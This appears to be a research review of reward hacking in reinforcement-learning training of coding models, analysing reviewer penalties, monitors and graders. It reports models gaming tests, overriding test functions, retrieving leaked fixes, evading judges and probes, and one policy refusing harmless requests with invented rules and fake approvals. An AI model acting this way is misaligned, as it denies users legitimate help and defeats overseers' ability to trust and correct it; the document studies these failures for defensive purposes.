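|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.84 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
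| Qwen3 235B | 0.67 | 0.04 | 1.25 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 1.27 |

At a penalty of 1, only Kimi K2.5 would have been good enough at the start of training. Even that result is optimistic, because the researchers chose the prompt and the thresholds on the same examples. For some reviewers, no penalty is large enough. The reviewer in *BenchShield* flagged honest attempts more often than hacks, so r − f is negative and a larger penalty would make hacking more attractive.

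In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a weaker condition for checkers with random errors. Learning goes in the right direction if the checker rewards right answers more often than wrong ones. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors, accuracy rose when this condition held and fell when it didn't. For a reviewer used as a gate, correct work keeps its reward 1 − f of the time and a hack keeps it 1 − r of the time, so the condition is r > f. Meeting it ensures that a hack earns less on average than a correct solution. But on a hard task most attempts at a correct solution fail, so the recall needed to deter hacking is much higher.

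A policy can ignore a hack even when the hack sometimes earns reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker accepted wrong answers that contained a particular trigger. With the word "python" as the trigger, the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, because the gain in reward over solving the tasks honestly was too small.

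### Choosing the size of the penalty

As the table shows, a larger penalty can make up for poor recall, but it also reduces the average reward for honest attempts, which is p − λf. An empty diff earns 0 because it never passes and gives the reviewer nothing to flag, so honest work beats doing nothing only if λ is below p/f. With a false-positive rate of 5%, that limit is 4 at a solve rate of 0.2 but only 1 at 0.05. On the harder task, if the reviewer's recall is 0.9, the penalty must exceed 1.12 to make hacking unprofitable, so no penalty meets both conditions.

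One solution is to apply the penalty only to attempts that pass the tests. An honest attempt then earns p(1 − λf), which stays positive for any λ below 20 at the same false-positive rate. On the harder task, a penalty just above 1.06 makes hacking unprofitable without making an empty diff the best choice. A penalty of exactly 1 is equivalent to a gate. The drawback is that the reward doesn't discourage hacks that fail the tests, because they receive no penalty.

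The developer can also lower the required recall by making hacks fail more often. If restored files and hidden tests stop half of them, the average reward for hacking under a gate falls from 1 − r to (1 − r)/2. At a solve rate of 0.2, the required recall drops from 0.81 to 0.62. This may be easier than improving the reviewer, and the policy can't change the result of a hidden test with a persuasive explanation.

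Easier tasks help for the same reason, as they raise p. A developer could leave out tasks that the policy almost never solves until the policy improves, but it would learn nothing from them in the meantime.

### What GRPO does with a missed hack

Under GRPO, undeserved rewards count for more on hard tasks, so even a single missed hack can change the policy a good deal there. Take a group of eight attempts, the size used in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). If a missed hack is the only success, the mean reward is 0.125. The sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, is about 0.354. The hack's advantage is:

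(1 − 0.125) / 0.354 ≈ 2.5

If the hack is one of four successes, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.535 and its advantage is only about 0.9.

Groups in which the hack is the only success are common only on hard tasks. If one of a group's eight attempts is a hack, the chance that the seven honest attempts all fail is 70% at a solve rate of 0.05, 21% at 0.2 and less than 1% at 0.5.

Even when the reviewer catches the hack in one of these groups, a gate gives all eight attempts a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing. In a group without an honest success, a gate can therefore reinforce the hack or have no effect, but it can't discourage it. A penalty of 2 can, because a caught hack gets a reward of −1 while the failures get 0, which gives the hack an advantage of about −2.5.

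With a gate, the break-even recall is the same under GRPO as in the simple calculation. Every reward is 0 or 1, so the approach more likely to earn a 1 also has the higher average advantage. With a larger penalty, the two recalls can differ because the penalty also increases the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. For a penalty of 2, a solve rate of 0.2, no false positives and one hack in a group of eight, the break-even recall is about five percentage points higher under GRPO than in the simple calculation.

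### What false positives teach

False positives hardly change the break-even point. At a solve rate of 0.2, raising the false positive rate f from 0 to 0.05 moves the gate's required recall from 0.80 to 0.81. The main harm is that false positives withhold reward for honest work, which discourages the policy from doing it.

Suppose all eight attempts at the duration parser are correct, and the reviewer wrongly flags one for its table of units. Under a gate, the flagged attempt has an advantage of about −2.5 and the other seven have about +0.35 each. The policy would have learned nothing from this group without a reviewer, so everything it does learn comes from the reviewer's mistake. If the false-positive rate is 5% and errors are independent, about a third of groups with eight correct attempts will contain at least one wrong flag. False positives therefore do the most harm on easy tasks,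 where almost every attempt passes, while missed hacks do the most harm on hard tasks.

If the wrong flags fall at random, their effects largely cancel out over many groups and mainly slow learning. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks when the rewards were correct. The average fell to 47.8 when the checker randomly rejected 10% of right answers, and to 46.8 when it randomly accepted 10% of wrong ones. Both drops are modest, but accepting wrong answers lowered the average more than rejecting right ones at the same error rate. This is some support for wrongly flagging a little more good work in order to catch more bad work, at least while the errors are random.

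Systematic errors are more serious because the policy can adapt to them. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. If a code reviewer wrongly flags necessary edits outside the main file, the policy might copy the units table into the parser instead of moving it to a shared file. The tests would still pass and the reviewer would flag less, so the developer could mistake worse code for an improvement.

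### Why the break-even point moves

The value of r is an average over the hacks that the policy currently produces, so it can change as training changes which hacks those are. The inequalities treat it as a fixed property of the reviewer.

The invented figures used earlier to illustrate exposure show how this can go wrong. The reviewer's combined recall on lookup tables is about 91%, well above the 81% that the gate requires at a solve rate of 0.2. But the reviewer catches only 20% of lookup tables stored in a separate data file, so that version of the hack gets an average reward of 0.8, compared with 0.19 for an honest attempt, and GRPO reinforces it from the start. Once data files make up more than about 22% of the lookup tables, the combined recall also falls below 81%. The developer should therefore check the inequality separately for each kind of hack in the labelled set before training,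 although this can still miss kinds that aren't in the set.

The solve rate also changes, usually in a helpful direction. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the recall required for the gate falls from 0.81 to 0.67, so a reviewer that starts with a recall of 0.9 has more margin. But if the policy meanwhile finds hacks that cut the recall to 0.6, hacking again earns more reward on average than an honest attempt, even at the higher solve rate.

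Recall stays fixed only when the policy can't influence the reviewer's errors, as with the simulated reviewer that flipped labels at random. Rad and colleagues note that a checker's error rates may drift during training, so their equation gives the direction of learning only at a given moment. Wong and colleagues found that their real judges became less accurate as training went on.

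## What a large training run with a reviewer achieved

*The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, reports results from training versions of Qwen-Turbo, an internal Qwen model, with automated review on tasks built from pull requests. The Qwen team used a quality judge to remove tasks with bad tests before training, and a behaviour monitor to lower the reward for suspected cheating during training. With the monitor, passes obtained through flagged behaviour almost disappeared and unflagged passes rose by half. However, both of these counts rely on the same monitor that was used to adjust the reward.

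### Removing tasks with bad tests

The quality judge is a language-model agent that works inside the task's sandbox. It reads the task description, the repository and the tests, runs commands, and judges whether the instruction is clear enough to attempt and whether the tests check what the instruction requires. In one bad task, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for a bitwise operator. In another, a test required a message containing a spelling mistake, so a correct solution would fail.

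The Qwen team compared the judge's answers with human labels. In the versions below, Qwen-Max judged each task three times, and the majority verdict counted.

| What the judge received | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.50% / 92.21% | 73.47% / 76.60% |
| Task and worked examples | 100.00% / 85.71% | 78.72% / 78.72% |
| Task, examples and the developers' fix | 100.00% / 83.12% | 75.93% / 87.23% |

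The judge was much better at recognising a vague instruction than a mismatched test. The paper doesn't define precision here, but it presumably means the share of tasks the judge approved that people also approved. If so, when the best version approved a task's tests, they still didn't match the instruction about a quarter of the time. The sample also seems small, since a precision of 75.93% fits 41 correct approvals out of 54.

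An imperfect filter of this kind is still useful because it can remove overly strict tests. These tests fail correct solutions, and a reviewer that can only veto cannot reverse those failures. The filter also never reads the policy's output, so the policy can't learn to influence it. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks no attempt solved were faulty far more often than tasks most attempts solved. A developer who keeps unsolved tasks because they look difficult may therefore be keeping many that are impossible.

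### How the policy behaved without the monitor

Before adding the monitor, the Qwen team ran an automated review of Qwen-Turbo's attempts on the training tasks. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. Overall, 59.99% of attempts passed. The last column of the table shows the share of all attempts that both showed the behaviour and passed, which is the product of the two columns before it.

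| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present | Share of all attempts that showed it and passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% | 11.9% |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | 1.7% |
| Changing the test runner or its settings | 8.25% | 41.47% | 3.4% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | 15.5% |
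| Choosing edits by guessing how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% | 5.0% |
| Retrieving a solution, such as the original diff | 4.32% | 72.34% | 3.1% |
| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% | 4.3% |

Retrieving a solution had the highest pass rate, 12.35 percentage points above the average. Looking up the fix was slightly above average, and everything else was below average. The team concluded that its safeguards had reduced the advantage of several known shortcuts, and that the harder problem was a policy that actively looks for answers.

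The pass rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a policy may take shortcuts mainly on hard tasks. If fitting code to the visible tests raised the pass rate on hard tasks from 30% to 50%, the behaviour would still have a below-average pass rate. GRPO would reinforce it anyway, because it compares attempts at the same task. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare attempts with and without the behaviour on the same tasks.

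Fitting code to the visible tests accounted for about a quarter of all passes, about five times as many as retrieving a solution. A reward that removed only the retrieved solutions would leave most of this special-casing.

The labels are also broad. In one attempt labelled as changing tests, the agent created a new file in Django's test folder to reproduce a bug. It had acknowledged an instruction not to modify the tests, but a new test that reproduces a bug doesn't make existing tests easier to pass. In another attempt, labelled as changing the test runner, the agent planned to skip a test on library versions that lacked the tested feature, which may be legitimate. The Qwen team calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", and the percentages are better read as signs of possible cheating than as counts of hacks.

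### The monitor and its results

The monitor receives a log of each attempt's commands, network accesses, Git operations, opened and edited files, and final diff. It compares this log with a set of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the risk that the policy has obtained a leaked answer, and how to respond. The patterns cover actions such as searching for the original pull request, opening its diff, and querying the identifiers of particular commits. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the training system applies a token-level penalty.

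*The Verification Horizon* doesn't give the size of the penalty, say which tokens receive it, or make clear whether a language model or ordinary code matches the patterns, details that matter to another developer. Between rounds of training, a language-model agent reads sampled trajectories and suggests new patterns, so a model influences which patterns the monitor uses even if code does the matching.

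The team then compared versions of Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor. An attempt counted as a clean pass if it passed the tests and the monitor didn't flag it. Each cell gives the result without the monitor, then with it. The last column adds flagged and clean passes.

| Benchmark | Attempts flagged | Flagged passes | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.49% → 2.13% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
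| SWE-bench Multilingual | 31.19% → 1.59% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30.60% → 0.20% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 37.76% → 1.31% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the flagged behaviour in this run, even though a token penalty can leave copied code with a positive advantage.

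The fall in all passes, from 68.79% to 61.09%, is no reason to reject the monitor, because the higher figure included many passes that depended on finding the answer. Someone who looked only at test results would miss this and conclude that the monitor had made the model worse. Flagged passes fell by 28 percentage points and clean passes rose by 20, so clean passes replaced nearly three quarters of the flagged ones.

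It is less clear that the monitored policy became a better programmer. The unmonitored policy passed 64.6% of its unflagged attempts (40.22 out of 62.24), and the monitored policy passed 61.3% (60.53 out of 98.69). This small difference doesn't show a loss of skill either, because the unmonitored policy may have looked for answers mostly on hard tasks, which would leave mostly easier ones among its unflagged attempts. The measure behind the 20-point gain also counts every flagged pass as a failure, even if the policy could have solved the task without help. Part of the gain may therefore come from the monitored policy using an ability that the unmonitored policy also had.

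Testing both policies in a sealed sandbox, as Jain's team did with finished models, would help separate skill from habit. The Qwen team disabled network access in a different experiment on writing whole repositories, but reports no such test for these two policies.

The size of the gain also depends on when training stops. In the unmonitored run, clean performance dropped sharply late in training, while the ordinary pass rate could stay high. An earlier checkpoint would have been a stronger baseline, but a developer watching only the test results might not have known to choose it.

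It is also uncertain whether the monitor caused all of the improvement. The paper's introduction attributes the result to the quality judge and the monitor together, while its results table compares training with and without the monitor. If the two runs also used different tasks, some of the improvement could come from better tests.

### Who decides what is clean

The monitor's verdict both lowers the reward in training and determines the final score, so a hack the monitor misses counts as a clean pass. Suppose a policy can copy the fix from GitHub, which the monitor flags, or recover it from a forgotten build file, which the monitor doesn't flag. Training against the monitor could shift the policy from GitHub to the build file. Flagged passes would fall to zero and clean passes would rise by the same amount, although the policy would still be copying every fix.

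The policy doesn't appear to have switched completely to hidden hacks. If it had replaced every flagged pass with an equally effective hidden hack, the total pass rate would have stayed about the same, but it fell by 7.7 percentage points. Some of the new clean passes could still be hidden hacks. The total pass rate can't show how many, because it counts honest solutions and hidden hacks equally.

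Special-casing, or fitting code to the visible tests, is the clearest candidate for a hack that the monitor missed. It had appeared in 30.00% of the attempts on training tasks. The example patterns in *The Verification Horizon* concern access to information about the fix, and the description doesn't show that the monitor also penalised special-casing. If it didn't, special-cased attempts would count as clean in both runs. The comparison between the runs would still be fair if special-casing was equally common in each, but penalising a policy for looking up answers increases its incentive to fit its code to the tests instead.

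The monitor may also flag honest work. For example, searching for the exact text of an error message is ordinary debugging, but it is also a good way to find the pull request that fixed the error. The Qwen team reports no recall or false-positive rate for the monitor, though it gives precision and recall for the quality judge. In *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, a judge rechecks attempts flagged by simple rules. The judge is instructed that "Most candidates are false positives" and that its job is to discard them. If many of the flags in the Qwen run were also false, the unmonitored policy cheated less than its 40.22% suggests, and the policy trained with the monitor partly learned to avoid suspicious-looking commands.

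A judge that reads the whole trajectory can still give wrong verdicts, as *BenchShield* showed. Monitoring for copied fixes is easier because the download appears in the log, but a monitor can't detect a fix that the model has memorised.

A fairer test would have another judge, or people, label attempts from both runs without knowing which policy had made them. It should also include a run with stricter rules and no monitor. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, reports finding the same kinds of leak. Its developers disabled Git commands, hid the repository's history and allowed connections only to approved services. One of their training configurations raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%. This gain can't be compared with Qwen's because the models and methods differ too much, but it shows that simple restrictions are a serious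 alternative to a monitor.

The argument for a monitor is that rules tend to miss new routes to reward hacking. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, published in March 2026, said that blocking certain network commands had "effectively eliminated" reward hacking. Three months later, *The Verification Horizon* cited that work among its earlier safeguards but still found solution retrieval in 4.32% of attempts. The two papers studied different models, so this doesn't prove that the original block failed, but it suggests that reading some trajectories and finding no hacks is a weak reason to stop looking.

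The Qwen result only indirectly supports using a reviewer that reads diffs. It shows that penalising suspicious behaviour can change a policy without making its test results collapse. But the monitor mainly looked for leaked answers, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer can teach a policy to avoid lookup tables or leave an unrelated module alone.

### Reviewers that block or report

Other developers use models to monitor training without necessarily changing the reward. Zhipu AI, for example, used a filter and a judge for GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, when the judge classifies a flagged command as cheating, the system blocks it, returns a dummy response and lets the attempt continue. Zhipu AI chose this partly because ending such attempts early could destabilise training.

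Blocking limits the damage from a false positive, because the policy loses one command instead of its whole reward. But it does little to discourage hacking directly, since GRPO can still reinforce a blocked command if the attempt later passes. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 tried to cheat more often than its predecessor, but gives no rate of hacking before or after the change.

Cursor used "agentic monitoring tools" to find and diagnose hacks while training its coding model. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that another agent had deleted. The model once found a leftover type-checking cache and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface. Neither hack involves downloading a fix, so a monitor that checked only for network access and Git use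 would miss both.

*Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) compiles what Anthropic's model cards, from Claude 2 to Mythos Preview, reveal about its methods. It describes a recurring practice of using the current best model to monitor the next generation's training trajectories. This account is second-hand, and monitoring a run doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor's verdicts affect the reward.

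### A grader that also judges the diff

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its MiMo models, describes the closest match to a combined reward that covers scope. Xiaomi used a grader in two ways, depending on the task.

For some tasks that the policy usually solves, an agent studies several earlier attempts and writes criteria for a good solution and good working habits. During training, a grader scores each new attempt against these criteria and the reward becomes:

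reward = test reward × solution score × behaviour score

An attempt that fails the tests still gets 0, however highly the reviewer scores it. A passing attempt with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets their product, 0.72, so the reviewer can still distinguish between attempts that all pass.

For the remaining coding tasks, when a group of attempts contains both passes and failures, a grader compares all of them. It can inspect the repository and run targeted tests. It ranks the passing attempts on five qualities, including making only the necessary changes and avoiding effects outside the task. If it confirms that an attempt relied on an external or leaked answer, that attempt's reward becomes 0. The training system then shifts some of the positive advantage from worse passing attempts to better ones.

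Suppose four of eight attempts at the duration parser pass. Two are honest parsers, one is the lookup table, and one includes the edit to `retry.py`. In this system, an attempt's initial advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, so each pass starts at +0.5 and each failure at −0.5. The grader gives the honest parsers a quality factor of 1 and the other two a factor of 0.5. After multiplying by these factors, the system scales the results so that the passing attempts keep the same total:

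scale = (4 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.33

honest parser = 1.33 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.67

lookup table or retry edit = 1.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.33

In practice, a cap limits the scaling. A harmless difference in style is less dangerous under this method than when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because no ranking can make a pass count as a failure. But the lookup table still gets a positive advantage. That advantage would become negative only if the grader treated the table as a confirmed hack, and the stated rule covers only external or leaked answers.

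*MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training of both its models. This figure has the same weakness as Qwen's clean pass rate, because it depends partly on the grader's judgement of what counts as a hack. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts across several kinds of task, so even 2% could mean about 500 hacks per step. Before training, the developers also removed leftover files, restricted the network and used an agent to search for remaining exploits, repeating the clean-up until the agent found none. They had also trained the model on corrected examples of its own earlier cheating. The result therefore supports using the grader and these other safeguards together, but it doesn't show how much the grader contributed.

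A separate comparison better isolates the effect of the online grader. The developers trained the smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, on coding tasks with and without the grader, then tested both versions on the DeepSWE benchmark of larger features. Without the grader, attempts quickly became longer, more of them hit the length limit, and gains in the pass rate slowed. With it, the pass rate continued to improve through step 52, while the number of turns stayed roughly stable. This suggests that judging quality need not reduce the pass rate, at least over a short run.

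The developers also audited the changes as a maintainer might. Policies trained without the grader increasingly hid errors, loosened input checks, added unrequested compatibility code and altered settings to suit the evaluation. Policies trained with it tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the request. This is the most direct evidence so far that including a reviewer in the reward can reduce off-task changes in a developer's full-scale training, but *MiMo-V2.6* gives no counts of these behaviors. The grader judged scope together with four other qualities and checked for leaked answers, so the comparison can't show what a scope flag would achieve alone.

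## How trained models learn to get past the reviewer

Neither the Qwen team nor Xiaomi could count the hacks its own monitor missed. Counting them requires an experiment in which ordinary code can identify which attempts are hacks, so that researchers can check the reviewer's verdicts throughout training. Wong and colleagues set up such an experiment by leaving a known loophole in a set of programming tasks. Most policies they trained against a plain reviewer still learned to hack, and the reviewers became less accurate as training went on.

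### From the blog post to the full paper

The experiment first appeared in a blog post, *Steering RL Training* (2025). The model being trained, Qwen3-4B without chain of thought, writes solutions to medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews. Each task names the function that will run the tests, and the model can override that function by defining its own with the same name. An attempt counts as a hack if it passes its own replacement tests but fails the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Without a reviewer, the model learned the hack in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models hacked on about 79% of the evaluation problems.

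Some of the post's results were encouraging. When the researchers used the true labels to penalise hacks, hacking stayed near zero, and the policies solved more problems than policies trained with the loophole closed. A penalty based on a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text, also worked. According to *Steering RL Training*, the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet none of the three runs hacked. With a simulated reviewer that was right 90% of the time, one of three runs hacked.

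A conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a medical chat task and reported that its best interventions matched the performance of training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The full paper has more evidence and is less optimistic. It has ten runs per design instead of three, and its coding runs last 400 steps instead of 200. The post's probe learned from labelled examples of reward hacking on the same kind of problem. A developer may not have such examples before the policy discovers a hack, so the paper's main probe learned from unrelated examples of deception. The paper also used open-weight judges that score suspicion from 0 to 10, instead of the post's judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave yes/no answers.

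### Most runs hacked despite a penalty

In the paper's standard setup, each training step covered 16 problems with 16 attempts at each. The rewards, described earlier, were 3 points for a pass, 0.5 for code that compiled and a loss of 3 for a flag. The main judge, Qwen3 235B, read the problem and the answer with its reasoning mode off. Its prompt explained the scoring and defined reward hacking, but did not mention the loophole. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if correct answers fell below half the starting model's rate.

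In most runs, the policy hacked despite the penalty. Policies trained against the judge were only slightly better at solving problems than the starting model, and far worse than policies trained with the loophole closed. Policies trained against the probe were slightly worse than the starting model.

The judge's original error rates are enough to explain why the policies learned to hack. By the break-even inequality, discouraging hacks with this judge required a penalty of about 1.25 times the reward for passing, but the actual penalty only equalled that reward. A policy could have learned the hack without changing how it was written, but the policies did change what they wrote, and the judge's accuracy dropped.

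### How the hacks changed

To find out what had changed, the researchers had a language model compare answers from different runs and list features that differed between them. A second model then checked a sample of answers for each feature, mostly from around the time hacking rose sharply. In the table, the first two columns of figures describe hacks, and the third describes all answers from runs without the loophole. The last column shows whether the judge was more likely (+) or less likely (−) to catch a hack with that feature.

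| Feature | Hacks, no reviewer | Hacks, judge penalty | Answers, no loophole | Correlation with being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5.4% | 29.0% | 15.8% | −0.03 |
| Labelled printouts of test examples | 4.8% | 20.5% | 0.0% | −0.03 |
| Prose introduction before the code | 19.6% | 36.6% | 49.1% | +0.13 |
| Remarks about the test function | 37.4% | 12.5% | 0.5% | +0.03 |
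| Admission that the code is broken, unfinished or inefficient | 41.7% | 5.6% | 7.4% | +0.17 |

The paper emphasises the first two rows. Explanations and printouts can make an answer look like careful work, and both became much more common under the penalty. The judge's prompt had warned that comments and explanations might not describe the code truthfully, but that evidently wasn't enough to stop the judge's accuracy from falling.

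The last row shows a larger change. Without a reviewer, about two in five hacks included an admission that something was wrong with the code, and the judge was better at catching these hacks. Under the penalty, the admissions almost disappeared. The policy seems to have learned to leave out admissions at least as much as it learned to reassure the judge. Stripping comments before review therefore removes some useful evidence along with the persuasion. The loss is probably small, because training against the judge removes most of that evidence anyway.

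These correlations are weak, and they don't show that any one feature caused the judge to miss a hack. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, since 37 of the 70 features and measures tested were statistically significant, when three or four would be expected. But the significance tests are approximate because answers from the same run resemble one another. Not every change was an evasion, either. Prose introductions became more common even though the judge caught more of the hacks that had them, and they are also common in answers from runs without the loophole.

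Policies trained against a probe can also evade it by changing their own internal activity, which the probe reads. The policies first found hacks whose text the probe had misjudged from the beginning. Later, their internal activity shifted so that the same text received a lower score. Wong and colleagues measured this shift by running the same answers through the starting model and the trained model. The probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was an average of 0.24 lower with the trained model. The policies received only a reward and had no direct access to the probe.

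The shift also happened in a run with no hacking, so training on large numbers of hacks can't fully explain it. The probe in that run was so sensitive that it wrongly flagged about 60% of answers at the start. The flags gradually disappeared as the policy's internal activity changed, and the probe's recall on a separate set of known hacks fell from 89% to 48%. The policy's behaviour looked fine, but the probe would have missed about half of any hacks that appeared later. A judge that is a separate model avoids this problem, since the policy can influence it only through text.

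### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also trained policies against simulated reviewers that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The 90% and 70% reviewers prevented hacking and preserved performance at least as well as the real judge and probe, even where the real ones had been equally or more accurate before training.

The difference is that a policy can't learn anything useful from an error that has nothing to do with its answer. Suppose that nine in ten hacks are plain and the tenth includes a reassuring explanation. A simulated reviewer misses 10% of each kind. A real judge might catch 95% of the plain ones and only half of the others, for an overall recall of about 90%, the same as the simulated reviewer's. Under the paper's rewards, these invented recall figures give:

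| Version of the hack | Average reward, random errors | Average reward, patterned errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| With an explanation | 0.80 | 2.00 |

When the judge's errors are random, it may miss a hack by chance, and GRPO will then reinforce that hack's wording. But the next hack with the same wording is as likely to be caught as any other, so over many attempts no wording gains an advantage. When the errors follow a pattern, explained hacks earn more reward on average, so they become more common and the judge's overall recall falls towards 50%, which is the effect that exposure measures.

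The paper's estimates for the simulated reviewer that was right 90% of the time, 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for honest work, follow from the same rewards. A caught hack keeps 0.5 points and a missed one keeps 3.5:

hack = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

For an honest attempt, the paper uses the solve rate of about 35% at the point when hacking usually took off:

honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

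The paper describes the last term as a penalty on the 10% of correct attempts that the reviewer wrongly flags. If the reviewer wrongly flagged only correct attempts, the penalty would be 0.35 × 0.1 × 3, or about 0.1, and the result would be about 1.45. The published figure of 1.25 fits only if the reviewer also flags 10% of honest attempts that fail the tests, as one would expect from flipping labels at random.

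At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so this reviewer shouldn't make honest work the better choice. It still did no worse than real monitors that had been more accurate before training. This may be partly because those monitors failed so often that they were easy to match, but the result also suggests that the real monitors lost much of their initial advantage once the policy began adapting to them.

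### Stronger judges and judges that reason

Policies hacked less when the judge was a more capable model. The researchers compared Qwen3 235B with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 as judges, using the same prompt. All four were between 85% and 92% accurate on the labelled attempts before training. During training, the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy.

Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 provide the clearest comparison. Both caught 67% of hacks before training and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest attempts, so these figures gave no reason to prefer either. Yet policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems without the loophole, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Recall on existing hacks doesn't measure how easily a policy can change its hacks to escape detection. Wong and colleagues tested only four judges, however, so the link between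 general capability and robustness is tentative, and they say that more judges need testing.

At the end of training, Qwen3 235B judged more accurately when it reasoned before scoring, while GLM 5.1 judged less accurately. With reasoning, many features that had been associated with missed hacks in the Qwen runs were associated with them more weakly or not at all. When GLM 5.1 reasoned, it missed more hacks in answers whose comments explained or justified the overridden tests. Reasoning may lead a judge to give such comments more weight, but the experiment doesn't test this.

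### Evasion carries over to other judges

A second judge that isn't used in the reward might catch evasion. The researchers tested this on three of the runs trained against Qwen3 235B by giving the policies' answers to the other three judges.

| Judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, used in training | 43% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19% to 50% |
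| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The other judges lost almost as much accuracy as the one used in training, although none of these runs used them for reward. The policy's learned behavior evidently wasn't specific to one judge's quirks.

Part of the drop may come from a change in the mix of attempts. A judge that misses hacks more often than it wrongly flags honest answers becomes less accurate as hacks become more common, even if its recall stays the same. If every answer were a hack, its accuracy would equal its recall. GLM 5.1's accuracy would then fall from 85% to 67%, which could account for more than half of the decline in the table. Kimi K2.5's would fall only from 92% to 87%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 87% to 84%, so those two judges must have become worse at recognising hacks.

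The result comes from three runs, so the intervals are wide. The paper also suggests that the judges may have been too weak or poorly prompted. All four had the same prompt, and one with different instructions or input might have been harder to get past.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a more dramatic case of transfer outside coding in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their policies answered general requests that have no tests, such as writing a short essay. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the 0-to-9 scores of a large reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained policies with GRPO, using a small judge's score as the whole reward, and checked the results with the reference judge.

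Every policy trained against a small judge that scored without reasoning first ended up with high scores from its own judge and low scores from the reference judge. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it, even at 14 billion parameters. Detailed criteria for each request didn't prevent it either, although they raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

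Policies trained against judges that reasoned first also earned high scores from the reference judge, which made these judges seem much better. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests. It cited an invented rule against each request, then added text made to look like an outside assessment approving the refusal. The researchers found this strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's prompt several times to target the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

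The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 and slightly below OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's harder prompts, it scored only 39.1%. A different policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two portions, again with deceptive answers.

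The small judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning and probably shared its weaknesses, so the first policy's success in fooling the reference judge is less surprising. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that material, the policies fooled only the judge they had trained against. The result with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence, because the small judges hadn't learned from that model. The effect still varied by policy, and those based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level on the benchmark.

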